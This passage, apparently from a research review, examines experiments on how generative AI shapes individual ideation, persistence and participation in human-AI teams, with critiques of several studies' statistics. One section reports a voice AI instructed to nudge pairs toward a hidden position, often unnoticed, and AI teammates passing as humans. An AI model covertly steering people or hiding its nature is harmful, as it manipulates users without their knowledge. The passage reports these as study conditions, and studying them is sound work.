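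Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also conclude that Midjourney users had fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but the evidence for this is weaker. Midjourney users drew 92 of the 277 sketches, or 4.6 each, the same average as the other 40 people. Compared with the unaided group alone, their statistical model gives a 76% probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches, but the reduction disappears after adjusting for time spent sketching. Raters sorted the sketches into 83 kinds to measure variety, and the probability that Midjourney reduced the number of kinds each person drew is 86%. Originality, measured as the share of other participants who had drawn nothing of the same kind, fell only from about 86% to 83%.

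The fixation may have started with the prompts. Of the 117 prompts, 52 repeated a word from the brief and 67 contained "robot", "chatbot" or a misspelling of it. Humanoid robots appeared in 206 of Midjourney's 468 images, and people often drew what they saw. The more of the example's features the latest images had, the more the next sketch tended to have (a correlation of 0.56). Copying would produce that correlation, but so would participants already having robots in mind and therefore both asking for them and drawing them. Assigning images at random could separate these causes, but here the participants' prompts determined the images.

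One participant moved away from the robot but fixated on Midjourney's pictures instead. After typing "goddess", the participant drew several women's faces that closely resembled those pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their score doesn't capture it because it counts only the robot's features, so experiments of this kind should also measure distance from the AI's output. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) extends the concept of fixation to that output.

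Later work has not settled how strong the effect is. *Inkspire* (2025) describes the experimental results on generative AI and fixation as contradictory, and explores whether low-resolution images leave designers more room for their own ideas. The kind of suggestion probably matters too. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) builds on work by Kim and Maher, who found that the conceptual distance of AI-generated inspirations affects people's own ideation. An AI that offers conceptually distant ideas might therefore draw people away from the obvious ones.

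Written suggestions can also have little influence. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), 460 people had two minutes per object to think of creative uses for things like a tyre or a table. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object and could use them. Their ideas were not clearly less varied than those of unaided people, either within one person's list or across the group. However, the seven ideas came at random from a pool of 20, so participants didn't all see the same ones.

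### Thinking before asking

If early suggestions anchor people's thinking, it should help to think alone first. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 60 people recruited online to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

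| Average per person | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Overlap with the AI's ideas (score) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Creative confidence (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Sense of control (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Credit to oneself (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Credit to the AI (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.2 |

The difference in the number of ideas narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063). The differences in overlap and in all five ratings were significant. The variety of each person's own ideas did not clearly differ (p = 0.19).

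The result for overlap is less impressive than it looks. People who wrote three ideas before seeing the AI's could not have copied those three, so the design guarantees part of the difference. Nobody rated the ideas for originality either. Qin and colleagues infer it from low overlap with the AI, and their overlap score has a flaw. For each human idea, it combines the similarities c₁ to cₖ with all k of the AI's ideas as

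overlap = √(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ²)

If every similarity equals c, the score is c√k, where k is the number of AI ideas, so the score grows with the number of ideas requested. With similarities of 0.3, someone who requested four AI ideas would score 0.6 and someone who requested nine would score 0.9. People who had the AI from the start may well have requested more ideas.

The questionnaire results are more convincing. Among people who used the AI from the start, creative confidence fell from 5.1 before the task to 4.6 after it, while among those who thought first it barely changed. Other experiments also found a loss of ownership. In an experiment with 486 people, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (*Partnering with Generative AI*, 2026) found that participants felt less ownership when the AI rewrote their ideas, but not when it helped them think by offering questions or suggestions. Mikeda cites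 an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people claimed 48% of the responsibility for ideas they had generated with ChatGPT, compared with 64% in the control group.

A weaker sense of ownership can be accurate, since someone who only selects from the AI's ideas has contributed less. It could still affect how willing people are to develop an idea further. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that a passive role in early creative steps can lower satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that strong writers may lose more from it than weak ones.

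Research on examples from other people doesn't clearly show whether it is better to see them before or after coming up with one's own ideas. Qin and colleagues cite work in which early or repeated exposure to examples improved creativity, and other work in which seeing other people's ideas during brainstorming led to fixation. A better test of AI timing would add a group that never sees the AI, and would separately analyse the ideas people had after the AI appeared.

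### Ideas after the AI is gone

If people's ideas stay more alike after the AI is gone, copying from the screen can't fully explain the similarity. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students for a week and tested them again on day 30. On days 2 to 6, 31 students did two creative tasks a day with ChatGPT and 30 did the same tasks alone. Everyone worked alone on days 1, 7 and 30. The ChatGPT users did much better while they had it but lost most of their lead on day 7.

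Their ideas nevertheless remained more alike. The average similarity between ideas was nearly equal on day 1, at 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other. On day 30 it was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others. This agrees with the signs of persistence in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis, but the groups were small and the day-30 test consisted of one task about a sponge. The paper's novelty results for that day are also inconsistent. The text reports no difference, but one of the tables shows significantly higher scores for the former ChatGPT users (p = 0.038).

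*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* finds that whether AI help has a lasting effect depends on the kind of help. After three rounds with or without AI, participants played Snake for a minute and then thought of uses for a new object unaided. People who had seen GPT-4o's ideas did about as well as people who had never had help. A third group had instead received strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming technique. Their unaided ideas were less original (p = 0.009) and less varied (p = 0.017) than those of people who had never had help, and the group's ideas were more alike.

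Perhaps a way of thinking stays with people longer than a list of ideas does. That would fit the results of Liu, Zhou and colleagues if five days with ChatGPT taught the students its usual ways of answering, but neither experiment tested this.

### Performance and persistence after the AI is gone

The most direct evidence on effort comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, ready to give the right answer on request. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three final problems unaided. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu, Christian and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

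| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by asking the AI. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu, Christian and colleagues screened everyone before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (d = −0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

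Unaided performance therefore seems to fall, though only a little in the better fractions experiment. The case for lower motivation relies more on the reading experiment, where the effect on skipping was d = 0.42. That experiment also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

The effect may depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. However, participants chose how to use the AI. The 12% who reported not using it solved 89%, well above the control group, which had also worked without help. These participants were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the same could be true of those who asked for hints.

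When researchers assigned the type of help at random, people who had received guidance later did worse on their own than people who had received answers. The second experiment in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* gave 640 people puzzles in which one word connects three others, as "book" connects "shelf", "log" and "worm". Some participants received guidance from GPT-4o in the form of related words to think about. They later solved 10.6 percentage points fewer puzzles unaided than people who had never had help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Participants who had received the answers did not do clearly worse than people who had never had help (p = 0.68).

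Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. A hint about fractions can teach a procedure that works on the next problem, and someone who asks for the answer instead misses the chance to practice it. A list of related words teaches little that helps with the next puzzle, and may get people used to waiting for associations instead of finding their own.

All these tests took place minutes after people lost access to the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels more laborious once people are used to getting answers in seconds. This effect could wear off quickly or grow with daily use. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) therefore treats a long-term loss of the ability to generate ideas as a hypothesis to test.

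### Three reasons to contribute less

A person might contribute less because they can't get away from the AI's suggestion, because they want to save effort, or because they correctly judge the AI's idea to be better. A simple inequality shows how these differ. Let a be the quality of the AI's idea, h the quality a person can expect from thinking further, and c the effort of doing so, measured in the same units. Someone who judges accurately but dislikes effort will accept the AI's idea when

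a > h − c

If a is greater than h, quality alone justifies accepting the AI's idea. If a lies between h − c and h, a person who accepts it gives up some quality to save effort. If a is below h − c, the person would gain by thinking further, so staying close to the suggestion looks like fixation or a misjudgment.

Experimenters can separate these cases by randomly varying the quality of the suggestion. People who judge well should drop the poor suggestions, while fixated people will reuse even their flaws, as Jansson and Smith's students did. Experimenters can also multiply the reward for quality by k, which changes the condition to a > h − c/k. People who were saving effort should then contribute more, while fixated people should change little. Timing experiments alone can't separate the explanations, because making people think first both delays the suggestion and forces them to put in effort.

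None of the experiments above varied both quality and reward, but some fit one explanation better than the others. On the fraction problems, participants' pay didn't depend on how many they solved, so asking for the answer was an obvious way to save effort. On the word puzzles, taking GPT-4o's answer was usually good judgment, and participants who could see its answers solved more puzzles.

The object task doesn't fit either pattern. GPT-4o's ideas scored 3.25 out of 5 for originality, and the people who saw them submitted ideas that scored nearly half a point lower. They could easily have copied all seven AI ideas for each object, but they submitted only about five, many of them apparently their own. They may have misjudged the AI's ideas or preferred their own.

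People's own accounts are mixed. One participant in Qin and colleagues' study said the AI had possibly made them lazy. Another found its ideas so good that it was hard to think of anything more creative. These accounts are unlikely to reveal fixation, because people can copy features without noticing.

Maier and colleagues call it algorithmic loafing when people reduce their effort and accept the AI's output with little reflection, by analogy with loafing in human groups. Mikeda rejects laziness as a general explanation, because a uniform drop in effort would not explain why users get better at steering the AI. In Mikeda's account, users shift their effort to prompting and refining. If Mikeda is right, measures of total effort could stay level while people contribute a smaller share of the ideas.

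### Extending the AI's ideas

Some people use the AI's ideas as a starting point. In the sketching experiment, one participant began with prompts such as "dragon", went through eight sets of images, considered a robot version of Einstein and then drew an abstract design unlike the example. Instead, some of Qin and colleagues' participants who had first thought alone used the AI to elaborate on ideas they already had.

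Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, describe several studies with similar results. In 87 stories that people wrote with a language model, Fundal and Bizzoni found that the human turns introduced more novelty and the model mainly elaborated on them. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that seeing AI ideas made people's ideas more varied, but not individually more creative. On a large art platform, Zhou and colleagues found that some AI users, who explored many outputs and filtered them, produced more novel work than similar artists who didn't use AI. The work of passive users did not become more novel.

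The art platform data can't show that exploring caused the difference, because inventive artists may explore more anyway. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some people to develop or reject several AI ideas before submitting one, and letting the rest use the AI as they liked.

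## Experiments with teams: who speaks and who is heard

A person working alone with an AI can ignore its messages, but in a team the other members also have to read them and may answer the AI instead of each other. A member can therefore lose influence even if they have just as many ideas. Most experiments on this compare all-human teams with teams that include an AI, and their results conflict on whether people say less when an AI is present.

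### Classroom teams with a GPT-4 teammate

Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, put 179 undergraduates into 37 teams of three students and 37 teams of two students plus a GPT-4 agent. Each team had 20 minutes in a text chat to rank 15 salvaged items by importance for survival after an imagined crash on the moon or in a remote, freezing place. Every member, including the AI, had a random nickname.

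The AI sent an average of 23 messages per session. Students working with it sent 17.2 each, a fifth fewer than the 21.5 sent by students in all-human teams, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). If every student counts as an independent observation, the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to about eight fewer messages per person. The true uncertainty is larger because teammates influence one another.

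The AI's messages were also much longer, although the researchers had told it to be brief. According to the paper's text, they were nearly three times as long as people's messages. The table of averages gives 8.0 words per message for the AI and 30.6 for the students working with it, but this contradicts both the text and the significance tests, so the two figures were probably swapped. If so, the AI wrote roughly 70% of the words in a mixed team.

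Much of what the AI said was repetition. Choi and colleagues measured how the meaning of each message related to the messages before it. The AI scored 0.45 for new information, compared with 0.58 for its human teammates and 0.55 for students in all-human teams. Its messages also resembled its own earlier ones about three times as closely as people's messages resembled theirs.

Talking so much did not bring the AI more responses. On a measure of how much a member's messages prompt replies from the others, the AI scored 0.10, its teammates 0.09 and students in all-human teams 0.08, and the differences were not significant. Students were also no less responsive to others when an AI was present. By these measures, people were heard about as much as usual. But the method infers responses from similarity of meaning. In a discussion of 15 items, almost any message about one of them, such as matches,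 will resemble an earlier message, so the method may count it as a response when it isn't one.

The transcripts are less reassuring. Once students had recognised the AI from its flat tone and long messages, they used it as a secretary, asking it to go over the list again, say what was left and confirm whether an item mattered. Choi and colleagues conclude that the students did less of the reasoning and deferred more to the AI's decisions. The AI could also misread casual remarks. When one student called the finished list "fire", meaning excellent, it explained that fire can't burn on the moon, which was why the team had ranked the matches 14th.

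Students working with the AI also used more social language (12.6% of their words, against 9.6% in all-human teams), and Choi and colleagues suggest that these students had taken on a more social role. Part of the increase may simply come from requests, because a dictionary-based count treats words in phrases such as "please" and "remind us" as polite or social. The significance test treats thousands of messages as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

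### One person fewer

The mixed teams had two people and the all-human teams had three, so the comparison measures the effect of adding an AI and removing a person at the same time. Three students sending 21.5 messages each make about 65 human messages per team. Two students at that rate would send 43, but the two in a mixed team sent 34. The missing person therefore accounts for about 70% of the drop in human messages, and only the remaining nine messages could reflect a change in how people behaved.

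Even those nine are ambiguous, because people in a chat write partly in reply to others, and students in mixed teams had only one other person to reply to. If each student in an all-human team sends half of the 21.5 messages in response to each teammate, a student who lost one teammate and got no replacement would send about 11. Students who got an AI as the replacement sent 17. On this assumption, the AI prompted about 60% as many messages as the person it replaced, so it was a poor substitute but did not suppress the students' messages.

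The opposite assumption is just as defensible. If a team needs a certain amount of discussion to rank 15 items, each person in a pair should write more than each person in a trio, and the raw figures would understate how much the AI suppressed human contributions. A control group of pairs without AI would show which assumption is closer to the truth. The team sizes were also not perfectly regular, since 74 full teams would have needed 185 students and only 179 took part.

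Parisi and colleagues instead kept all three people in their charity discussions and added an AI, and people wrote almost as much as they did without it. The AI facilitated the conversation rather than solving the problem, which may have left people more to say.

### AI teammates that pass for people

*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* used nearly the same design but found a different result. Paid online participants had ten minutes to rank 12 items in a winter plane crash scenario. Twenty-eight groups had three people, and 64 had two people and a GPT-5 agent that was either supportive or contrarian. Nobody told the participants that a teammate might be an AI. The agent wrote casual English with occasional typos, and people correctly identified it less than 30% of the time.

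People sent about as many messages with an AI in the group as without one. The median participant sent 10 messages in the all-human groups, 12 with the supportive AI and 11 with the contrarian one, and these differences were not significant. Messages were slightly shorter with an AI present, but that difference was not significant either.

Participation was also about equally even in all three conditions. The equality score (1 − G, based on word counts) was 0.871 without AI, 0.890 with the supportive AI and 0.881 with the contrarian one. If the score covers only the people, though, it favours the mixed groups, because a Gini coefficient tends to be lower in smaller groups. When n members' word counts vary independently around the same mean μ, with an average difference Δ between any two members, the coefficient is roughly

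G ≈ [(n − 1) / n] × Δ / (2μ)

The first factor is 2/3 for three people and 1/2 for two, so pairs should have about three quarters of the Gini coefficient of trios even if nobody behaves differently. That would raise the expected equality score from 0.87 to 0.90. The observed scores are slightly below 0.90, but the difference is far too small to suggest that the AI made participation less equal.

The posting rule may explain much of the result. About every 25 seconds, the agent checked the chat and had a 50% chance of posting. Over ten minutes, that comes to 24 checks and about 12 messages, close to what a person sends. The agent also could not post more than three messages in a row. The experiment therefore tested an AI that the researchers had designed not to dominate.

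### Why the message counts differ

| | Choi and colleagues | *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* |
|---|---|---|
| People | Undergraduates in class | Adults paid online |
| Time | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| AI messages per minute | 1.15 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Messages per minute from each person in all-human teams | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Length of AI messages compared with teammates' | Three to four times | About 1.7 times |
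| Did people recognise the AI? | Often, by its tone and length | Less than 30% of the time |
| Messages per person, with AI / without | 17.2 / 21.5 (mean) | 11–12 / 10 (median) |

Neither the task nor the AI's posting rate can explain the difference. Both experiments used survival rankings, and in both the AI posted about as often as a person in an all-human team. Small samples might explain why the undercover experiment found no significant reduction, but its medians were slightly higher with an AI.

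The remaining possible causes are the length of the messages and whether people knew they were talking to an AI. Long messages take time to read and may already contain what someone was about to say. People who know a teammate is an AI feel free to hand it chores and feel no need to answer it out of politeness. The two causes are hard to separate in the classroom experiment because the long messages helped people recognize the AI. An experimenter could separate them by giving some teams short messages and others long ones, and telling half the teams in each group that the writer was an AI.

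The participants' motives may also matter. People paid to take part in an online discussion have a reason to keep typing, while a student in class can stay quiet. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), which reports a larger experiment, excluded 67 of 1,047 people because they had sent fewer than five messages and kept them very short. This is sensible quality control, but it could also remove people whom an AI had silenced. The two undercover experiments used the same pilot study and posting rule, and their participants probably overlap, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

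An AI can crowd people out more easily when it speaks, since listeners have to wait for it to finish. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared spoken communication in all-human teams and in teams where an AI took one of the roles. People in all-human teams spoke more often and for longer in every role. In the mixed teams, the AI talked more than the people did. This fits production blocking, but the AI had again replaced a person, so people also had one fewer human colleague to talk to.

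Teams can sometimes talk less without losing anything useful. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) points out that people spend part of their teamwork building rapport and repairing conflicts, which isn't necessary with an AI partner. Some of the missing messages could therefore be pleasantries that the team did not need. A raw message count cannot distinguish missing pleasantries from withheld proposals, so researchers would need to count proposals, objections and reasons separately.

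### Belonging and status

People can feel less safe in a team even when they keep talking. Yan and colleagues had 905 people discuss a survival ranking, an ethical dilemma or a film plot in 572 groups of three, where none, one or two of the members were AIs. Again, participants did not know whether their group included an AI. Afterwards they rated their psychological safety, meaning how safe they felt taking risks and raising problems in the team. One contrarian AI lowered this rating by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups, and two lowered it by 0.88. Supportive AIs made no clear difference.

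Participants could barely tell the AIs from people, labelling 31% of the AI teammates as AI and 28% of the human ones. So the contrarian AI did not make people uneasy merely because they knew it was a machine. A disagreeable person might well have had the same effect, but the experiment had no human contrarians for comparison. People in the undercover experiment wrote as many messages with the contrarian AI as without it, so a team's message count could hold steady even when its members feel less safe speaking up.

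Other evidence on belonging is mostly self-reported. *Coordinating Minds*, a conference poster, describes a randomised trial in which undergraduates solved a problem in teams with or without an AI. The all-human teams reported more mutual learning and said they had considered members' ideas more inclusively. That could mean that the AI displaced the students' ideas, or that people don't experience an exchange with an AI as mutual.

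Status in a team may depend on how proactive the AI is. In *The New Social Image* (2026), participants often saw a competent and proactive AI as boss-like and felt that it diminished the team lead's role. An equally competent but less proactive AI seemed closer to a teammate. An AI that was proactive but not competent seemed like a subordinate who was still learning and needed correction. The AI's competence therefore threatened the lead's standing mainly when the AI also took the initiative. An organisation can change how readily an AI speaks up without reducing its ability.

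### Whether people loaf

It is harder to tell whether team members are loafing than whether they are silent, because they may be thinking hard while sending few messages, or sending many that forward the AI's suggestions.

In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) had 28 people brainstorm and evaluate ideas in seven groups of four, with a chatbot available in each group's Discord chat. Some participants handed their work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. Matussek and colleagues conclude that AI does not inherently increase loafing. This is good evidence that not everyone slacks off once a chatbot is available. But seven groups are too few to reveal much about the average effect, and a few people who stop contributing can matter a great deal in a group of four.

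*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), another small study, asked people about their own loafing after they had talked with a voice AI in three different arrangements. It found no difference between the arrangements for participants assigned flexible preferences. Those assigned strong preferences reported the least loafing when the AI sat at the table with them. This result is fragile because the reported test statistic (5.76 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to p = 0.056, not the 0.046 in the paper, and the text and a figure caption disagree about which arrangements differed. All three arrangements included the AI, so the study can't show whether people would have worked harder without it.

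None of these studies measured effort directly. The incentive tests described earlier for individuals would also work for teams. Researchers could pay members of some teams for their own contributions and members of other teams for the joint result, then test whether an AI widens the difference between the two groups.

### Borrowed words and shared attention

An AI that says little can still influence what people talk about and the words they use. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested whether this influence continues when people talk to each other. In the first experiment, 97 people answered five customer complaints with ChatGPT, which was set to be either empathetic or formal. They then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

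People working on the same complaints will use many of the same words. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared each spoken remark with the words the speaker's own chatbot had used and with those the other version had shown someone else. The average remark shared 3.00 words with the speaker's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other one (p = 0.0185). The effect is real but small, about one extra word in every five remarks. The paper's estimate of roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word remark is hard to reconcile with these counts.

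In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people worked by video call on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. At fixed intervals, a "Puzzle Master" played recorded messages that were either helpful or not, in either a human or a robotic voice. To measure the voice's influence, Riedl and colleagues tracked the names that teams used for parts of the puzzle. They compared how the names changed for parts the voice had just mentioned and for parts it hadn't, which controls for the general drift towards a shared vocabulary.

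After the AI voice gave a message, the share of mentions of a central part of the puzzle that used the AI's term rose by 6 percentage points on average. The rise was 15 points when the voice was human and helpful, and close to zero when it was robotic and unhelpful. Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned. Yet 77% of participants did not regard it as a member of their team, and many did not trust it.

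The shift in attention is not surprising, since a hint about the octopus curse should lead people to discuss it. Riedl and colleagues acknowledge that a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects. The recorded voice also couldn't respond to anyone, and every team heard one, so the experiment doesn't show that AI steers a team more than another source of hints would. But if one AI gives the same cues to many teams, their attention could shift in the same direction even while people do nearly all the talking.

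### Where the AI sits in a video call

Johnson and colleagues tested whether the layout of a meeting changes how much influence the AI has. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners advised a fictional school on three questions, such as how to divide space in a school on Mars. A voice AI called Lisa joined each discussion, with instructions to nudge the participants towards a position they didn't know about.

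In the roundtable arrangement, Lisa sat beside the two people on screen and could speak whenever the conversation paused for at least three seconds. In the peripheral arrangement, she appeared smaller and outside the circle, and could only raise a hand until somebody clicked to invite her in. In the breakout arrangement, each person had to go to a private room to consult her, and she couldn't hear the main discussion.

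The arrangement affected who supplied the ideas. At the roundtable and in the breakout rooms, Lisa contributed many of the new ideas and facts, and the people mostly combined and developed them. In the peripheral arrangement, pairs often came up with ideas first, and Lisa then reworked them. This resembles the effect of making individuals think before they consult an AI, except that nobody made these pairs wait.

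The protection often didn't last. Many participants were curious about the raised hand and invited Lisa in sooner than they had planned. Most pairs then kept her at the table for the rest of the discussion, even when she visibly annoyed them. Removing her could mean negotiating with the other person, and some participants thought clicking to remove her wasn't worth the effort.

People sometimes helped keep each other in the conversation. Lisa tended to side with whoever had the stronger preference, and that person often softened their position or drew the other back in. One participant worried that a partner might feel their "ideas were getting crowded out" by the participant and Lisa. In the private rooms, people could not do this for each other. In one pair, each person asked Lisa for help against the other's arguments, and other participants returned with only the points that supported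 their own side.

When the AI, Lisa, joined the pair's conversation, both people could hear it push its agenda and challenge it together, but their politeness gave it more chances to speak. When they talked to it privately, they could leave whenever they liked, but they often failed to notice its influence because Lisa exerted it while agreeing with them. Participants' ratings of how much Lisa influenced the final decision did not differ between the arrangements, but if they hadn't noticed the influence, their ratings wouldn't reflect it.

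### Limiting the AI's share of turns

Designers can also limit how much the AI says. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams through five weeks of short problem-solving chats with an AI called Alex Ivy. The platform kept the AI to about 30% of turns so that it would not crowd out exchanges between people. The AI challenged quick agreement in some teams and encouraged quiet members to contribute in others.

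The teams had about three students each, so an equal share for the AI would have been a quarter. The 30% limit allowed it more than that, but less than the 40% of messages that the AI sent in the earlier classroom experiment. Nixon and colleagues did not include teams with an unlimited AI or teams without AI, so they can't tell whether the limit made people talk more.

A limit on turns also leaves the length of each turn open. If the AI takes a share t of the turns and its messages are r times as long as people's, its share of the words is

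w = rt / (rt + 1 − t)

An AI that takes 30% of the turns writes 30% of the words if its messages are as long as everyone else's, and 56% if they are three times as long. To keep an AI with messages that long to 30% of the words, the platform would have to limit it to one turn in eight. Shortening its messages would have the same effect without making it wait so long to correct a mistake.

Students rated the restrained, encouraging version of the AI less helpful in every session that Nixon and colleagues analysed, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet teams using it rated their own collaboration lower than other teams did at the start and higher by the end. The AI may have helped quiet members join in, or the teams may have bonded over their irritation with it. The teams that found it least helpful improved the most, which fits the second explanation, but with 17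 teams, Nixon and colleagues couldn't separate the two.

The same students expressed less agreement and used less social language when replying to the AI than when replying to one another. They seem to have treated its messages more as material to process than as part of the conversation. This may protect the exchange between people if the AI doesn't take up too much of their time.

Within each team, students rated the AI as more helpful in sessions where it said more. A company that used such ratings to improve an AI teammate would therefore have a reason to make the AI talk more, unless the company also tracked how much the people contributed.

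## Experiments with teams: what mixed groups produce

A team can lose human contributions without producing worse work, because the AI may supply as much as the people leave out. Detecting this requires comparing the mixed team with people working without AI, to see whether the joint result suffered, and with the AI working alone, to see whether the people added anything. Most experiments make only the first comparison.

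### New products at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) describes the most realistic of these experiments. In one-day online workshops, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real problems from their own business units, knowing that the heads of those units would see the best proposals. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert raters scored each solution from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

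| | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Solutions in the top 10% | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% | 381 |
| Pair | 0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than those without, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). AI did not lower the average score, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that it helped pairs.

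A human colleague seems to have mattered less once AI was available. Having a colleague raised quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. From a similar calculation, the researchers suggest that about 60% of a lone worker's gain from AI comes from the AI doing what a human teammate would otherwise have done. This would be crowding out as measured by results, but the evidence is weak. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.17 for the difference between the two effects, so chance could easily explain it. A colleague may still have mattered for the best work, since pairs with AI reached the top 10% about twice as often as individuals with AI (p = 0.06).

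Solutions written with AI were more than twice as long, which could have impressed the raters. The researchers found no link between length and quality among people without AI, but those solutions averaged only about 400 words, so this doesn't show how raters responded to 900-word solutions. The five initial ideas that everyone wrote down first are better evidence against length as the explanation, because those ideas were already better with AI.

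AI also changed whose expertise the solutions reflected. Without it, commercial staff working alone tended to propose market-oriented solutions and research staff technical ones. With it, the difference disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to lean one way or the other, which the researchers attribute to the more influential member getting their way, and pairs with AI clustered in the middle. They measured this with a bimodality coefficient, which is higher when a distribution has two peaks:

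b = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

An even spread has a b of 0.555. Pairs without AI had 0.564 and pairs with AI had 0.482, so even without AI the distribution barely had two peaks. The researchers conclude that AI helped both members contribute. But an AI that wrote equally about technology and marketing could also produce a balanced solution, whatever the two people knew. Because the analysis treats each pair as a unit, it can't distinguish pairs in which AI helped a quieter member contribute from pairs in which both members deferred to GPT-4.

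The researchers counted a sentence as the AI's if it was at least 90% similar to one the AI had produced. By this measure, more than 75% of the final text came from the AI in a substantial share of solutions, while other participants kept none of the AI's text. A high share doesn't prove that a participant was passive, because the AI may have been writing up expertise the participant had put into the prompts.

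The solutions written with AI were also more similar to one another, which the paper mentions only in an endnote. Its main text argues that AI did not homogenize ideas, because the gap in quality between each participant's best and worst ideas stayed the same. But ideas can differ widely in quality and still describe much the same product.

People were also worse at choosing among ideas they had developed with AI. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for random choice. The researchers suspect that the AI's approval made people less critical, or that people understood the ideas less deeply because they had not fully worked them out themselves. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average because the whole set was better.

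GPT-4 never worked alone in this experiment, so nobody can tell how much the professionals added to what it would have produced anyway.

### A guessing game with people and AI

Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, did include AI-only groups, and found that people added a good deal. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "lantern". After each guess they saw a score based on how close its meaning was to the target's:

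score = 201.69 × cos(guess, target)

A correct guess therefore scored about 202, although players did not know this. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses each, and the player in each round saw the best guess so far. In human groups, a different person played each round, and in AI groups, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round. In mixed groups, the computer assigned each round at random to a person or to Gemini, which gave people 5.1 of the ten rounds on average. Li and colleagues also had some people play all ten rounds alone.

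The best guess in a round scored 88 on average in mixed groups and 65 in AI-only groups. Mixed groups also did better than human groups over the whole game because they reached good guesses sooner, but the human groups had caught up by the last two rounds.

In AI-only groups, Gemini looked for words close to the hint in 99% of rounds, even when the hint was poor, whereas people looked nearby when the hint was good and tried something unrelated when it wasn't. In a mixed group, a person could move the search away from unproductive words, and Gemini could then work through the words around a promising guess. Some of the benefit came from having different kinds of player. Groups that combined Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 73, compared with 65 and 64 for the two models separately, but this was well below the score with people. Making Gemini's output more random made its guesses more varied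 but didn't improve scores.

People in mixed groups made a higher proportion of unique guesses than people in all-human groups, which is the result that bears most directly on crowding out. If the AI's hints had anchored them, they should have made fewer unique guesses. Li and colleagues conclude that people explored more when AI was present.

People's higher proportion of unique guesses in mixed games could instead be due to the number of guesses they made. They made about 51 of the 100 guesses in a mixed game and all 100 in a human one. If players drew every guess at random from the same 100 words, 100 guesses would contain about 63 different words (63%), while 50 guesses would contain about 39 (79%). The proportion would rise without any change in behaviour. The paper describes no correction for this, and Gemini's proportion of unique guesses also rose in mixed games, as one would expect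 if the number of guesses were responsible. Overall, games with AI had less variety. The proportion of unique words was 0.86 for people playing alone, 0.58 in mixed groups and 0.37 in AI-only groups, and human groups also had more variety than mixed ones.

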